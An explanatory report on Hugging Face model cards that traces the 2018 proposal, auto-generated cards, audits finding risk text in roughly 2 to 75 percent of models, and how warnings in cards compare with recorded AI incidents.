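# What Hugging Face model cards say about safety, and what disclosure rules would change

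## What a model card is and how Hugging Face uses it

A model card is a document that developers publish with an AI model to describe its training, intended uses, test results and limits. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed the format in 2018. It has since become the main form of documentation on Hugging Face, a website where anyone with an account can publish a model for others to download. Uploaders are responsible for their own cards. Some fill in every heading, while others publish a card generated by software.

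By September 2026, Hugging Face held more than 3 million models and had more than 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia agreed that month to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In October, Stan (2026) wrote in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. On December 4, EconoTimes reported in *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) that the companies still expected to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.

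### Open weights and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computer and alter it.

The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model (the base model) further on new data. A hobbyist might fine-tune a general chatbot on a few thousand legal questions to improve its legal answers. This training changes the same weights that produce the rest of the model's behaviour, including any tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so a fine-tuned model can differ from its base model in safety as well as skill. People also publish quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware; adapters, which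 are small sets of extra weights that a user adds to a base model; and merges, which combine several models into one.

These alterations accumulate. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced 146 derivatives of a single IBM language model, Granite 3.1. IBM's model had 18 direct descendants, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantized. Only two of the 18 had descendants, yet the family spanned five generations. Someone who downloads a model from the last generation relies on choices that several strangers made, and the cards may be the only account of those choices. Little can be learned about them from the weights. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the Open Source Initiative argued that when developers release weights without data or code, "upstream development decisions become the defaults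 downstream".

### The 2018 proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed model cards in response to failures that nobody had documented in advance. Commercial face-recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and this became known only after companies had begun using the systems. The paper describes the same pattern in older industries. For instance, drug developers had run trials with only male participants, and women later received overdoses.

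Mitchell and colleagues proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that could affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. In the quantitative analyses, the core of the record, developers would report results separately for each relevant group of people, and for combinations such as age and gender together, because a good average can hide a bad result for a minority. The section on intended use would also list uses that the developer ruled out, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys.

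Mitchell and colleagues wrote two example cards. One covered a model that detects smiles in photographs. It listed "fun applications" such as cartoon smiles among the intended uses and ruled out emotion detection. It also gave four error rates by age and gender. Among older men labelled as smiling, the share who were not smiling was much higher than in other groups. The other card compared two versions of a toxic-comment detector. The first performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did better. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with every release. On a site full of fine-tuned models, that is a lot of work, because each one is in effect a new release with its own results.

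The proposal was brief but fairly demanding on safety. Under the prompt "Risks and harms", developers were to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm was and how large it could be. If they could not determine these things, they were to write that they had considered them and that the answers remained unknown, so readers could tell whether anyone had thought about a risk.

Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself", and they doubted that standardisation could soon prevent misleading cards. They recommended outside audits and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) alongside model cards. They also assumed that a developer would release a model only after a careful review had found that its foreseeable benefits exceeded its foreseeable risks. The steps for uploading a model to Hugging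 Face include no such review.

### The card on Hugging Face

Every model on Hugging Face has a repository, which is a folder of files with a record of changes. The model card is the README.md file in that folder, and the site displays its text on the model's page. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* guide, the file begins with a metadata header in YAML, a simple format of field names and values that software can read. The rest of the file is ordinary text.

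The header does most of the practical work. It holds the model's licence, languages, training datasets and task, and the site uses these fields to filter search results and to link related pages. One field, `base_model`, names the model from which the uploader started. A typical entry is:

`base_model: HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta`

Hugging Face uses this line to show the base model on the new model's page and to infer whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge. For a merge, the uploader lists two or more base models. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* also advises people who publish quantized versions to fill in the field and document differences in performance. This may be the most useful line in the file for a reader concerned with safety, because it leads to the original developer's card and any tests reported there. If the line is missing, the reader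 has to find the model's origin some other way.

The header has much less room for information about risk. An uploader can add the tag `not-for-all-audiences`, which makes visitors click through a warning before they see the card. The uploader can also put test scores in the header, which could include scores on safety tests. Any other safety information goes in the text.

Hugging Face's suggested template for the text of a model card, the *Annotated Model Card Template*, keeps the main concerns of the 2018 proposal and has a section headed "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". It defines a bias as a stereotype or an uneven performance across groups, a risk as a socially relevant issue that the model might cause, and a limitation as a likely way for the model to fail. The section's prompt is broad: "What are the known or foreseeable issues stemming from this model?" Narrower questions come later,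 under "Societal Impact Assessment", where the uploader can report whether the model is safe for children and whether anyone has tested it for nonconsensual sexual imagery or violent content.

The template marks the societal assessment as optional but not the main risk section. This difference matters little because the whole card is optional. Hugging Face "highly recommends" a card but tells developers in *Building a model card*, a chapter of its online course, that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models" and that a card need not include every section.

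The template's guidance on test results also departs from the original idea. Hugging Face still describes separate results for each group as the ideal, but adds that uploaders most commonly use the results section for overall scores on standard tests. The template has a field for the base model but none for how the new model's safety compares with it. An uploader can therefore complete every heading without saying how fine-tuning affected the model's refusals.

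Hugging Face describes three roles for filling in the template: a developer who ran the training, a project organizer who understands the model's scope, and a "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer or an ethicist who can analyse how technology and society interact. Hugging Face considers the sociotechnic necessary for the parts on bias and risk. One person may fill all three roles, as a hobbyist working alone must.

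### How a card can appear without an author

Many people fine-tune models with Trainer, a tool in Hugging Face's Transformers software library. The tool can write and publish a card on its own. Hugging Face's *Sharing* guide and the reference page Hugging Face's *Trainer* describe most of the process, which runs as follows:

1. The user downloads a base model, chooses some new data and sets one option, `push_to_hub=True`, before training starts.
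2. When training ends, the user runs a one-line command to upload the result.
3. The software drafts a card from the information it already has. If the base model came from Hugging Face, the draft takes over its name and, by default, its licence. The software also adds the training settings and the test results.
4. The software has no information about what the model is for or where it fails. Under those headings it inserts placeholder text: "More information needed".
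5. The command publishes the card with the weights.

The user has written none of the card. Hugging Face calls it a draft, and the file includes a comment that the user "should probably proofread and complete it", but the card is uploaded whether or not they do.

The model card file in one uploader's Hugging Face repository, *test_trainer*, still contains the comment about proofreading. The link to the model that was fine-tuned is blank, and the card says the training was "on the None dataset", apparently because the software had no name to insert for either the model or the dataset. "None" is the Python programming language's word for an empty value. The card does give the model's loss, a measure of its error on the test data, as 0.0033. The headings for the description and for intended uses and limitations have only the placeholder under them.

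A user who uploads a model directly, without Trainer, can get an even emptier card. One card on Hugging Face still has the template's unfilled title, *Model Card for Model ID*, and its fields for the developer, licence, languages and base model all contain "[More Information Needed]". A reader learns very little except that the model works with the Transformers library.

This kind of automation helps because a person working from memory might get the training settings wrong or leave out the base model's name. But the software can report only the information it handles during training, which does not include foreseeable misuses. The resulting cards can therefore give precise error rates but no safety information. Such cards are common. Laufer and colleagues found the words "automatically generated", or the same words reversed, in the cards of about 30 percent of derivative models. Some of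 those uploaders may have completed the card and left the phrase in, so the figure does not measure how many cards nobody edited.

### Who uploads models and who reads the cards

Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring review that industry's share of development on the site fell from around 70 percent before 2022 to roughly 37 percent in 2025. Over the same period, unaffiliated developers' share rose from 17 to 39 percent. Individuals and small collectives now do much of the quantizing, adapting and redistributing of base models. These figures are shares of downloads. Individuals probably make up a larger share of uploaders, because a few models, many of them from large organizations, attract so much of the traffic. The 200 most popular models, about 0.01 percent of the total, account for 49.6 percent of downloads, while about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each.

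Because of this lopsidedness, a survey of every card on the site mostly describes models that hardly anyone uses. A survey of the most popular models covers much more of what people run, but it can miss the small uploaders who have the least help in writing a card.

Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* lists developers, students, policymakers, ethicists and people affected by a model as the intended readers of model cards. It says a single document could be accessible to all of them, but acknowledges that such a document is difficult to develop. Readers often have a decision to make and need facts that distinguish one model from another. A programmer may be choosing between two models, or a developer may want to know whether a base model suits a new purpose. Huang counts more than 200,000 companies that use the site to discover, evaluate, customize and deploy AI, and a company's security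 staff may have to approve a model before colleagues can install it.

### Boilerplate, and three questions about disclosure

A card can have text under every heading and still lack such facts. Boilerplate is disclosure that would read the same for many different products and so tells the reader little about this one. Here are two invented sentences about the same imaginary model:

> Like all language models, this model may produce harmful or inaccurate content, and users should test it before deployment.

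> After we fine-tuned this model on Spanish customer-service chats, it gave a drug dose in reply to 61 of 200 medical questions, compared with 9 of 200 for its base model. We did not test it in any other language.

The first sentence is true of almost any language model, while the second would be false of nearly any other model. The second gives a number, a comparison and a condition, and a pharmacy reading it would know to look for another model. Specificity is the degree to which a disclosure is tied to one product in this way. Length is a poor guide to specificity, since an uploader can write a page of general warnings without reporting a single test. Placeholder text is a separate problem and is easier to notice, because the reader can see that the answer is missing.

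The most basic question about model cards is which facts about safety they leave out, and for which kinds of model. A fuller card would be of limited use if nobody acted on it, so a second question is whether disclosure changes the behavior of the developers who must write it or the users who read it. Almost no one has been legally required to publish model cards for long enough to settle that, but there is a longer record for the risks that US companies must list in their annual reports and for the warnings on prescription drugs. Both fields also bear on a third question, which is what form of disclosure stays specific once everyone must produce it and lawyers, templates and software begin to supply the wording.

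## What the large audits of model cards found

Researchers have studied what model cards leave out mainly by downloading cards in bulk and searching the text with software. These audits found some text about risk for anywhere from 2 to 75 percent of models. The 2 percent figure comes from an audit that covered most of Hugging Face and excluded placeholder text. The 75 percent figure comes from an audit of only the 500 most downloaded models, in which a single word such as "capabilities" was enough for a card to count. The 2 percent figure is the better estimate for a community model picked at random.

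### The 2022 audit

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models that Hugging Face listed on October 1, 2022. Only 32,111 (42.8 percent) had a card. The paper's text gives 44.2 percent, which does not match its own counts. The models with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads, so most of the models without cards had few users.

Because uploaders use many different headings for the same subject, Liang and colleagues searched both headings and text for keywords and sorted each section into a standard category. A mention of carbon dioxide, for example, put a section under environmental impact. They found a training section in 74.3 percent of cards, a limitations section in 17.4 percent and an evaluation section in 15.4 percent. Only 2 percent had a section on environmental impact, and 542 of those 639 sections repeated the standard wording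 of two automatic training tools. Audits of this kind therefore count text that tools insert as well as what developers choose to report.

They also grouped the sentences in the limitations sections by theme. About 30 percent of these sections discussed problems with the training data, and 27 percent discussed limitations of the model itself, such as a warning that a summarizing model might ignore everything after the first 1,024 tokens (words or fragments of words). About 12 percent had a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not a clinical diagnostic tool. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89 percent of the limitations sections had a disclaimer, while only about half discussed the data and about half discussed the model.

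The evaluation sections tended to give overall scores. They seldom included separate results for different groups of people, which the 2018 proposal had made the core of a model card.

### Empty risk sections in 2024

By the summer of 2024 Hugging Face had about ten times as many models, and two teams audited it a month apart. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, downloaded 461,181 cards in July. They searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, misuse, out-of-scope uses, responsibility or safety. Most of the sections they found were empty, and most of the rest were copies:

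| Cards | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a risk section | 64,116 | 13.9% |
| With content in the risk section | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| After removing exact copies | 2,672 | 0.6% |

Uploaders had left the template's request for information in place in 52,983 of the 64,116 risk sections. Another 1,465 had no substance, and some of these only referred the reader to another card. Rao and colleagues used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from the remaining 9,668 cards and compared them with recorded incidents. They checked the extraction by hand on 50 cards and agreed with it 90 percent of the time.

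Many of the warnings in a copied section probably still apply if the uploader has only stored the original developer's model in a smaller format. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the copied text then describes the model as it was before. The counts do not separate these two cases.

In *Responsible AI in the OSS* (open-source software), Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) started with data from June 15, 2024 on 700,072 repositories. They excluded those with restricted access and kept 456,545 models that were ready to run or build on. They used a scanner made by Hugging Face staff to find which sections uploaders had filled in, then deleted the standard phrases that templates and training tools insert. One of these is a sentence stating that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model". This apparent warning comes with the template and names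 no risk, so a search that kept it would count many empty cards as complete.

After this cleaning, 2.2 percent of the models had documented risks, 15.9 percent had a reported evaluation, and about 0.7 percent had reported carbon emissions. Only about one model in a thousand had all three.

The match between 2.1 and 2.2 percent is partly luck, because Rao and colleagues' figure is a share of cards, while Chakraborti and colleagues divided by usable models, including those with no card. The underlying counts are better evidence of agreement. Rao and colleagues found 9,668 cards with real content, and Chakraborti and colleagues' 2.2 percent of 456,545 models is about 10,000, even though the two teams used different search methods and different ways of discarding filler.

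### Whether risk reporting got worse

Rao and colleagues ran the same search on the October 2022 cards and concluded that reporting had declined, with risk sections falling from 17 to 14 percent of cards. But their paper gives two different figures for the number of 2022 cards with risk sections, 5,546 and 4,546. The larger is probably right, because it is 17.3 percent of the 32,111 cards, close to the 17.4 percent that Liang and colleagues found in the same cards. If the smaller were right, the 2022 share would have been 14.2 percent and there would have been almost no decline.

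Both of those shares count headings, including ones with nothing underneath. The share of cards with content in their risk sections changed much more. In 2022, only 367 of the risk sections lacked substance, so at least 4,179 cards, or 13 percent, had some content in theirs. By 2024, that share had fallen to 2.1 percent. The number of cards with such content had roughly doubled, but the total number of cards had grown fourteenfold.

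The share of cards with risk content fell mostly because uploaders became less likely to copy someone else's warnings. They now more often publish an empty template or no risk section at all. With exact copies removed, cards with risk content made up 1.0 percent of the total in 2022 and 0.6 percent in 2024, so original writing about risk was rare in both years.

The decline also depends on which models are counted. Schölzel (2024), in *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, tracked models with at least three likes. Over the three years to September 2023, the share of their cards with a heading on risk, bias, limitations, safety or ethics rose from 10 percent to between 15 and 20 percent. The fall across the whole site may therefore reflect a surge in uploads that attracted little interest, rather than less care among established developers.

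Schölzel notes that Hugging Face released new templates and a card-writing tool in December 2022. This could be why empty sections became so common afterwards, since a template makes it easy to publish a risk heading with nothing under it. Schölzel also found that uploaders rarely change a card after finishing it, so an empty risk section will probably stay empty.

### Bills of materials for AI

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, audited only models with some evidence of use, keeping the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads from a snapshot of 2,942,466. Rather than search the cards directly, they used software to convert each repository into a standard file, an AI bill of materials, and counted which fields had an entry.

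A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their licences, much as a bill of materials in manufacturing lists a product's parts. If someone finds a security flaw in one component, a company with such a list can quickly check which of its programs contain it. An AI bill of materials adds the things a model depends on, such as its base model and training datasets, and information about its limitations and safety. Because the file uses named fields instead of prose, a company could check thousands of models automatically.

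Erfan and colleagues made their files with a free generator from OWASP, a software security organization. The user enters a model's name, and the generator collects what it can from the card, the metadata and the configuration files. Across 97,940 models, it found a licence for 73 percent, a training dataset for 39 percent, technical limitations for 16.74 percent and a safety-risk assessment for 9.76 percent. It found nothing on intended use or ethical considerations for any model.

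Those zeros are not a believable description of the cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular Hugging Face models, describes the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4, which has sections on intended use, misuse and out-of-scope use. The OWASP generator also found no test metrics anywhere, although the earlier audits found evaluations in about 15 percent of cards. The software probably either has no working rule for these fields or puts the information somewhere else. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the software's extraction method may affect which fields appear. A company that relied on such a file could wrongly conclude that a developer had never stated what a model was for.

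The software can also overcount. Nearly every file had an entry in the description field, but Erfan and colleagues found only 211 descriptions with more than placeholder content. They did not report the same check for limitations or safety, so the rough estimates of 16.74 and 9.76 percent may include template text.

The generator scores each model out of 100 for completeness, and the average was 54. It can always fill in basic fields such as the name and version, which inflates the scores and is largely why every model scored at least 46.6. On the part of the score that covers the model card, the average was under 20 percent.

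The generator found limitations for 49 percent of models whose repository had both a link to a research paper and a named training dataset, compared with 7 percent of models whose repository had neither. Of the 18,667 models with no paper, dataset or licence, only 1.3 percent had a safety-risk assessment. Readers could treat a missing licence or dataset as a quick sign that the card probably has nothing on safety either.

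### The 500 most downloaded models

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) audited the 500 most downloaded models on January 11, 2026. All but two had a card, and 85 percent had an explicit licence. The audit found safety information for 376 models (75.2 percent) and a use policy, which lists what people may not do with a model, for 106 (21.2 percent).

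The 75.2 percent figure depends on a list of keywords that Chae and colleagues based on a US government guide to AI risks. Some of the keywords clearly concern safety, such as "malware" and "nonconsensual", but others are everyday words, such as "availability", "environment", "synthetic" and "capabilities". A model card that mentions coding capabilities would count toward both information security and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These were the two most common categories, with 288 and 256 models. The word list is a more likely explanation for those counts than widespread discussion of nuclear weapons.

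So 75.2 percent is a loose upper limit. The other 124 of the 500 most downloaded models may be more informative, because their cards contained none of these words, not even the everyday ones.

Chae and colleagues did not count Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, as having a use policy, because its policy is on a website and neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2 percent of the sample, so roughly 40 percent of the models had a policy somewhere, but in about half of these cases a person reading the card would not learn of it.

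Two smaller studies of selected cards also gave high figures. In *Learning From the Best*, a keyword search of 18 popular cards found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 subjects, marking each subject as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. About 65 percent of the cards covered safety evaluation and about 60 percent covered bias and fairness, though often only superficially. More than 90 percent covered the model's architecture, test scores and the computing power it needed.

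### Why the figures run from 2 to 75 percent

| Audit | Data | Models or cards | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | July 2024 | 461,181 cards | Risk section with content | 2.1% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | June 2024 | 456,545 usable models | Risk section with template wording removed | 2.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Entry in safety-risk field | 9.8% |
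| Rao and colleagues | July 2024 | 461,181 cards | Any risk section, even if empty | 13.9% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Entry in limitations field | 16.7% |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 cards | Limitations section | 17.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 100 most downloaded | Limitations section | 39% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 2025 | 100 selected cards | Any mention of safety evaluation | about 65% |
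| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | 500 most downloaded | Any word from a safety list | 75.2% |

Audit figures depend most on whether auditors count empty sections. In Rao and colleagues' data, counting headings gives a figure more than six times as high as counting only sections with content.

The results also depend on which models an audit covers. Liang and colleagues used the same method throughout and found limitations sections more than twice as often among the 100 most downloaded models as among all cards. The 100 cards in the *AI Transparency Atlas* are not typical of the site, because more than 90 percent of them had test scores, compared with about 16 percent of usable models in 2024.

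The figures are even lower as a share of all models. More than half of the models had no card in 2022, so 17.4 percent of cards was only 7.5 percent of models. Rao and colleagues' 2.1 percent of cards was 1.3 percent of all repositories. This makes some other results hard to compare with these. Pepe and colleagues found information on bias for 18 percent of 159,000 Hugging Face models, according to a summary in *When Models Meet Users* (2026). That is close to Liang and colleagues' 17.4 percent, but it is a share of models, not cards.

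Keyword searches can miss real warnings as well as count false ones. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documents they studied, including 97 for usage information alone. A search for the standard headings may miss a warning about misuse that appears under "Notes". The share of community models with real risk text is therefore probably somewhat above 2 percent. It is plausibly near 10 percent for models with at least a hundred downloads, and could be 40 percent or more for the best-known models, counting risk text of any quality.

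### Which models have risk documentation

Chakraborti and colleagues also looked at what kinds of models document their risks. They could include only models whose size and amount of data were known, which left 7,092. (They give 7,902 in the abstract, but 7,093 models had the necessary information and they removed one outlier, so two digits seem to be swapped.) These models were unusually open, and 7.9 percent of them documented risks.

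The team used logistic regression, which estimates how each of several characteristics relates to the odds of an outcome when the others stay the same. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For example, a 20 percent chance means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.

The odds of documenting risks were about 2.5 times as high for models that reported an evaluation as for those that didn't. The regression coefficient was 0.913, and *e*^0.913 is 2.49. Chakraborti and colleagues describe models with an evaluation as "149.2% more likely" to document risks, but that is the increase in the odds, not the probability. If 6 percent of models without an evaluation documented their risks, for example, 2.49 times the odds would mean that about 14 percent of models with an evaluation did.

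Careful developers may both run evaluations and write about risks, so this does not show that the first leads to the second. Models with a figure for carbon emissions had almost nine times the odds of documenting risks, which suggests this explanation is right, since measuring emissions would hardly reveal a model's other dangers. Larger teams were also more likely to document risks, while people who had uploaded many models were less likely. There was no clear difference between subject areas, and models trained on medical or financial data were no more likely to have risk documentation than the rest.

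The result was different for the 789 of the 7,092 models that had entered the first edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face. That edition ran from May 2023 to June 2024 and ranked language models by their average score on six tests of skills such as school science, mathematics and common sense. Among these models, one whose accuracy was one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher had 53 percent lower odds of documenting risks. For a model with the group's average 8.7 percent chance of documenting risks, that would mean a drop to about 4 percent.

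Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that competition on a single score draws attention away from safety. That is plausible, since a high rank brings publicity. But only about 69 of the 789 models documented any risks, and the regression estimated the effects of 24 characteristics from these few cases. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than its exact size. The data also come only from the leaderboard's first edition, and none of the other audits tested whether the result holds for later rankings.

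### Popular models and fuller cards

Liang and colleagues found that popular models had longer and more complete cards. The average card had 191 words, while cards for the top 100 models averaged 521. Chae and colleagues, by contrast, found no relation between downloads and the number of safety keywords in a card. Download numbers explained less than 1 percent of the variation.

Part of the explanation is that Liang and colleagues compared the top models with the entire site, including many abandoned uploads, while Chae and colleagues compared the top 500 with one another. Popularity may separate serious projects from abandoned ones but be of no use for ranking the serious ones. Chakraborti and colleagues' regressions fit this pattern. Models with more likes had slightly higher odds of documenting risks in the sample of 7,092, but not among the 789 on the leaderboard.

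This cannot be the whole explanation, because Liang and colleagues' figures also show a difference near the top. Limitations sections appeared in 39 percent of the first 100 cards and 22.1 percent of the first 1,000. That works out at about 20 percent for the 900 cards below the top 100, only slightly above the 17.4 percent for all cards. So in 2022 the advantage was mostly confined to the top 100, and Chae and colleagues included counterparts of those models.

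The mix of developers behind the most popular models has probably changed. In 2022, 67 percent of the top 100 cards had a citation section, a sign of close ties to academic research. By 2026, the top 500 included many models from a few large companies with very different habits. Chae and colleagues found many safety terms in the cards from Google and Meta and few in those from Qwen, though all three have very popular models. They concluded that who developed a model predicts its card's safety text better than downloads do. The two studies also used different measures, and a card can have a limitations section but contain few of the listed keywords. Among well-known models, a high download count is not a reason to expect a better card.

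### What completed risk sections leave out

The audits of content suggest that many completed sections are boilerplate. Rao and colleagues found that the extracted risks repeated the same few concerns in many different wordings. Some were too vague to use, such as warnings that a model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion". One developer gave a warning that would apply to any large language model, writing that theirs "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models".

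Other developers described specific limitations. Some named a language or dialect their model handled badly. One reported poor results on images with JPEG artifacts (blurring and blockiness from image compression), and another reported that a model was unreliable at recognizing fear. Users can respond by testing the weak point or choosing another model.

Chae and colleagues found a more serious gap in the popular cards. Developers often warned that a model could produce harmful content but did not explain how they had tested it, what failures they had seen or what kind of request had caused them. A safety team would want to know, for instance, whether a model that refuses a direct request for dangerous instructions will comply when the user frames the request as role-play or builds up to it over several messages.

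The cards also rarely explained whether another AI system had influenced the model. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or have another model grade its answers, and the new model can pick up the other's biases and refusal patterns. If the card omits this, companies that build on the model cannot tell where its safety behaviour came from. Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card that would ask for this information.

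### Accuracy and readers

These audits examined what developers wrote, and none of the teams ran the models to check it. Chakraborti and colleagues state that they did not judge whether a card's risk documentation was sufficient for the model. If a developer writes that a model refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests, a text search gives the same result whether the developer measured that figure, copied it from the base model's card or made it up. An audit of the card would also miss thorough testing if the developer published the results only in a paper or on a website.

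The counts also don't measure whether anyone reads the cards. Liang and colleagues separately tested whether adding cards increased downloads, but a person can download a model without reading about its limitations. Many downloads don't involve a person, because companies' software can fetch a model every time it starts.

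## How the risks named in cards compare with recorded harms

An uploader who writes a careful risk section may still warn about the wrong things. Rao and colleagues compared the risks in model cards with risks that researchers have named and harms that journalists have reported. Bias and technical failures dominated the cards. Fraud and other deliberate misuse made up more than a fifth of the reported harms but hardly appeared in the cards.

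### How a language model sorted the risks

The cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, including repeats. The risks named by researchers came from the MIT Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The recorded harms came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly news articles submitted by contributors. Its editors group articles about the same event into one incident. By January 2025 it held 869 incidents, based on 4,406 media reports.

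A risk in a card may be three words long, while an incident is an account of an event. To compare them, Rao and colleagues used the repository's seven categories of risk. The repository's compilers had already sorted their 967 entries by hand. For the cards and incidents, Rao and colleagues gave the category definitions to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and had it choose one category for each item. The model's answers vary between runs, so they ran it three times on each item and kept a category that came up at least twice.

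GPT-4o's sorting matched the team's own on 84 percent of a sample of 50 card risks, and the compilers' on 83 percent of the repository's entries. Some of the disagreements were not clear errors. For example, one entry mentioned false information, discrimination and privacy leaks, and GPT-4o put it under misinformation while the compilers had put it under discrimination. Neither check covered the incidents.

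GPT-4o wrongly classified 32 of the repository's entries, or about 3 percent, as malicious use, more than it wrongly assigned to any other category. Errors of that size could change a category's share by a few percentage points, which matters for the smaller differences between cards and incidents but not for the largest one.

### What the cards emphasize

| Category | Model cards | Researchers' list | Incidents |
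|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | about 40%, including model failures | 27% |
| Model failures and limitations | 37% | (included above) | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

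Discrimination and model failures account for 81 percent of the risk mentions in cards and 51 percent of the recorded incidents, so developers' main concerns correspond to real harms. The incidents include a Google image search for chief executives that showed 11 rows of men before the first woman, a Barbie doll, and a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers.

The largest gap is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15 percent of all incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence another 7 percent. Scammers used deepfake videos (realistic fakes of identifiable people) to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Rao and colleagues also describe misinformation as a blind spot, but the difference between cards and incidents there is only three points, which is too small to mean much given the sorting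 errors.

Card entries about misuse can also be vague. Rao and colleagues extracted the risk "outputs realistic faces" from the card of a text-to-video model. This could refer to a scam, a political forgery or fake pornography, so a reader can do little with it. By contrast, users can easily check their own documents against another card's warning about trouble with "texts longer than 128 tokens". Developers can observe a technical failure while they test a model, but misuse usually happens after someone else has downloaded it.

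### Why the percentages are hard to compare

Rao and colleagues counted every mention, so a warning that 500 uploaders had copied would count 500 times. However, they give the same main percentages for a catalogue of 2,863 risks with repeats removed. If both sets of figures are right, copying has little effect on the percentages. But the match is surprisingly exact, so they may have used one set of percentages for both.

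A more serious problem with the comparison is that the cards and the incidents describe different kinds of AI. About 62 percent of the models on Hugging Face were language models, and only 17 percent of the risks in the catalogue involved models that produce something other than text. Image, voice and video generators now account for around half of reported incidents, according to an MIT tracker that uses the same incident database. The developer of a model that sorts film reviews has little reason to warn about deepfake scams. Some of the gap between cards and incidents on malicious use is therefore probably due to the kinds of models people upload, not to developers overlooking risks.

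Most incidents also involve finished products, such as a robot or a search engine, in which the model is one component. Someone who uploads a model may not know what others will build with it. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers miss misuse because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour.

Their extraction method could also have missed some warnings. They told GPT-4o to separate risks from mitigations, meaning steps that reduce a risk. It might have classed an instruction not to impersonate anyone as a mitigation, which would leave that warning out of the comparison.

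### What incident databases leave out

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a harm has to pass through several filters before it enters a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user gets through easily. A credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country may never appear, because no victim can afford to pursue the case and no journalist covers it.

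The AI Incident Database also depends on a small group of people. By the spring of 2026, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes how one person's research can change the totals. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including 25 about political influence. Of those 25, 14 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of fake media around its election and searched for earlier cases.

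Entries can also differ greatly in how much harm they represent. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 entries, some about a single person and others about large numbers of users. They estimated that together these entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations.

Even a clear rise in incidents is hard to interpret because it could come from more dangerous systems, wider use or more press coverage. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incident reports rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. A separate news monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, shows incidents falling as a share of all AI news.

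These biases weaken some comparisons more than others. A model that cuts off long texts will rarely make the news, so the lower share of model failures among incidents does not show that developers worry about them too much. Slow harms such as job losses are also unlikely to appear as single events, which Rao and colleagues acknowledge when they describe researchers' attention to those harms as forward-looking.

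The finding about malicious use is more reliable because it depends mainly on what the cards contain. If the 4 percent share applies to all 37,401 mentions, the cards had about 1,500 mentions of malicious use. Even if each were in a different card, only about 15 percent of the 9,668 cards with any risk content would mention malicious use, or 0.3 percent of all cards. So even developers who write about risk seldom warn that someone could use their model to deceive or exploit people, although this is a common kind of reported harm. The data do not show that better warnings would have prevented any of the incidents.

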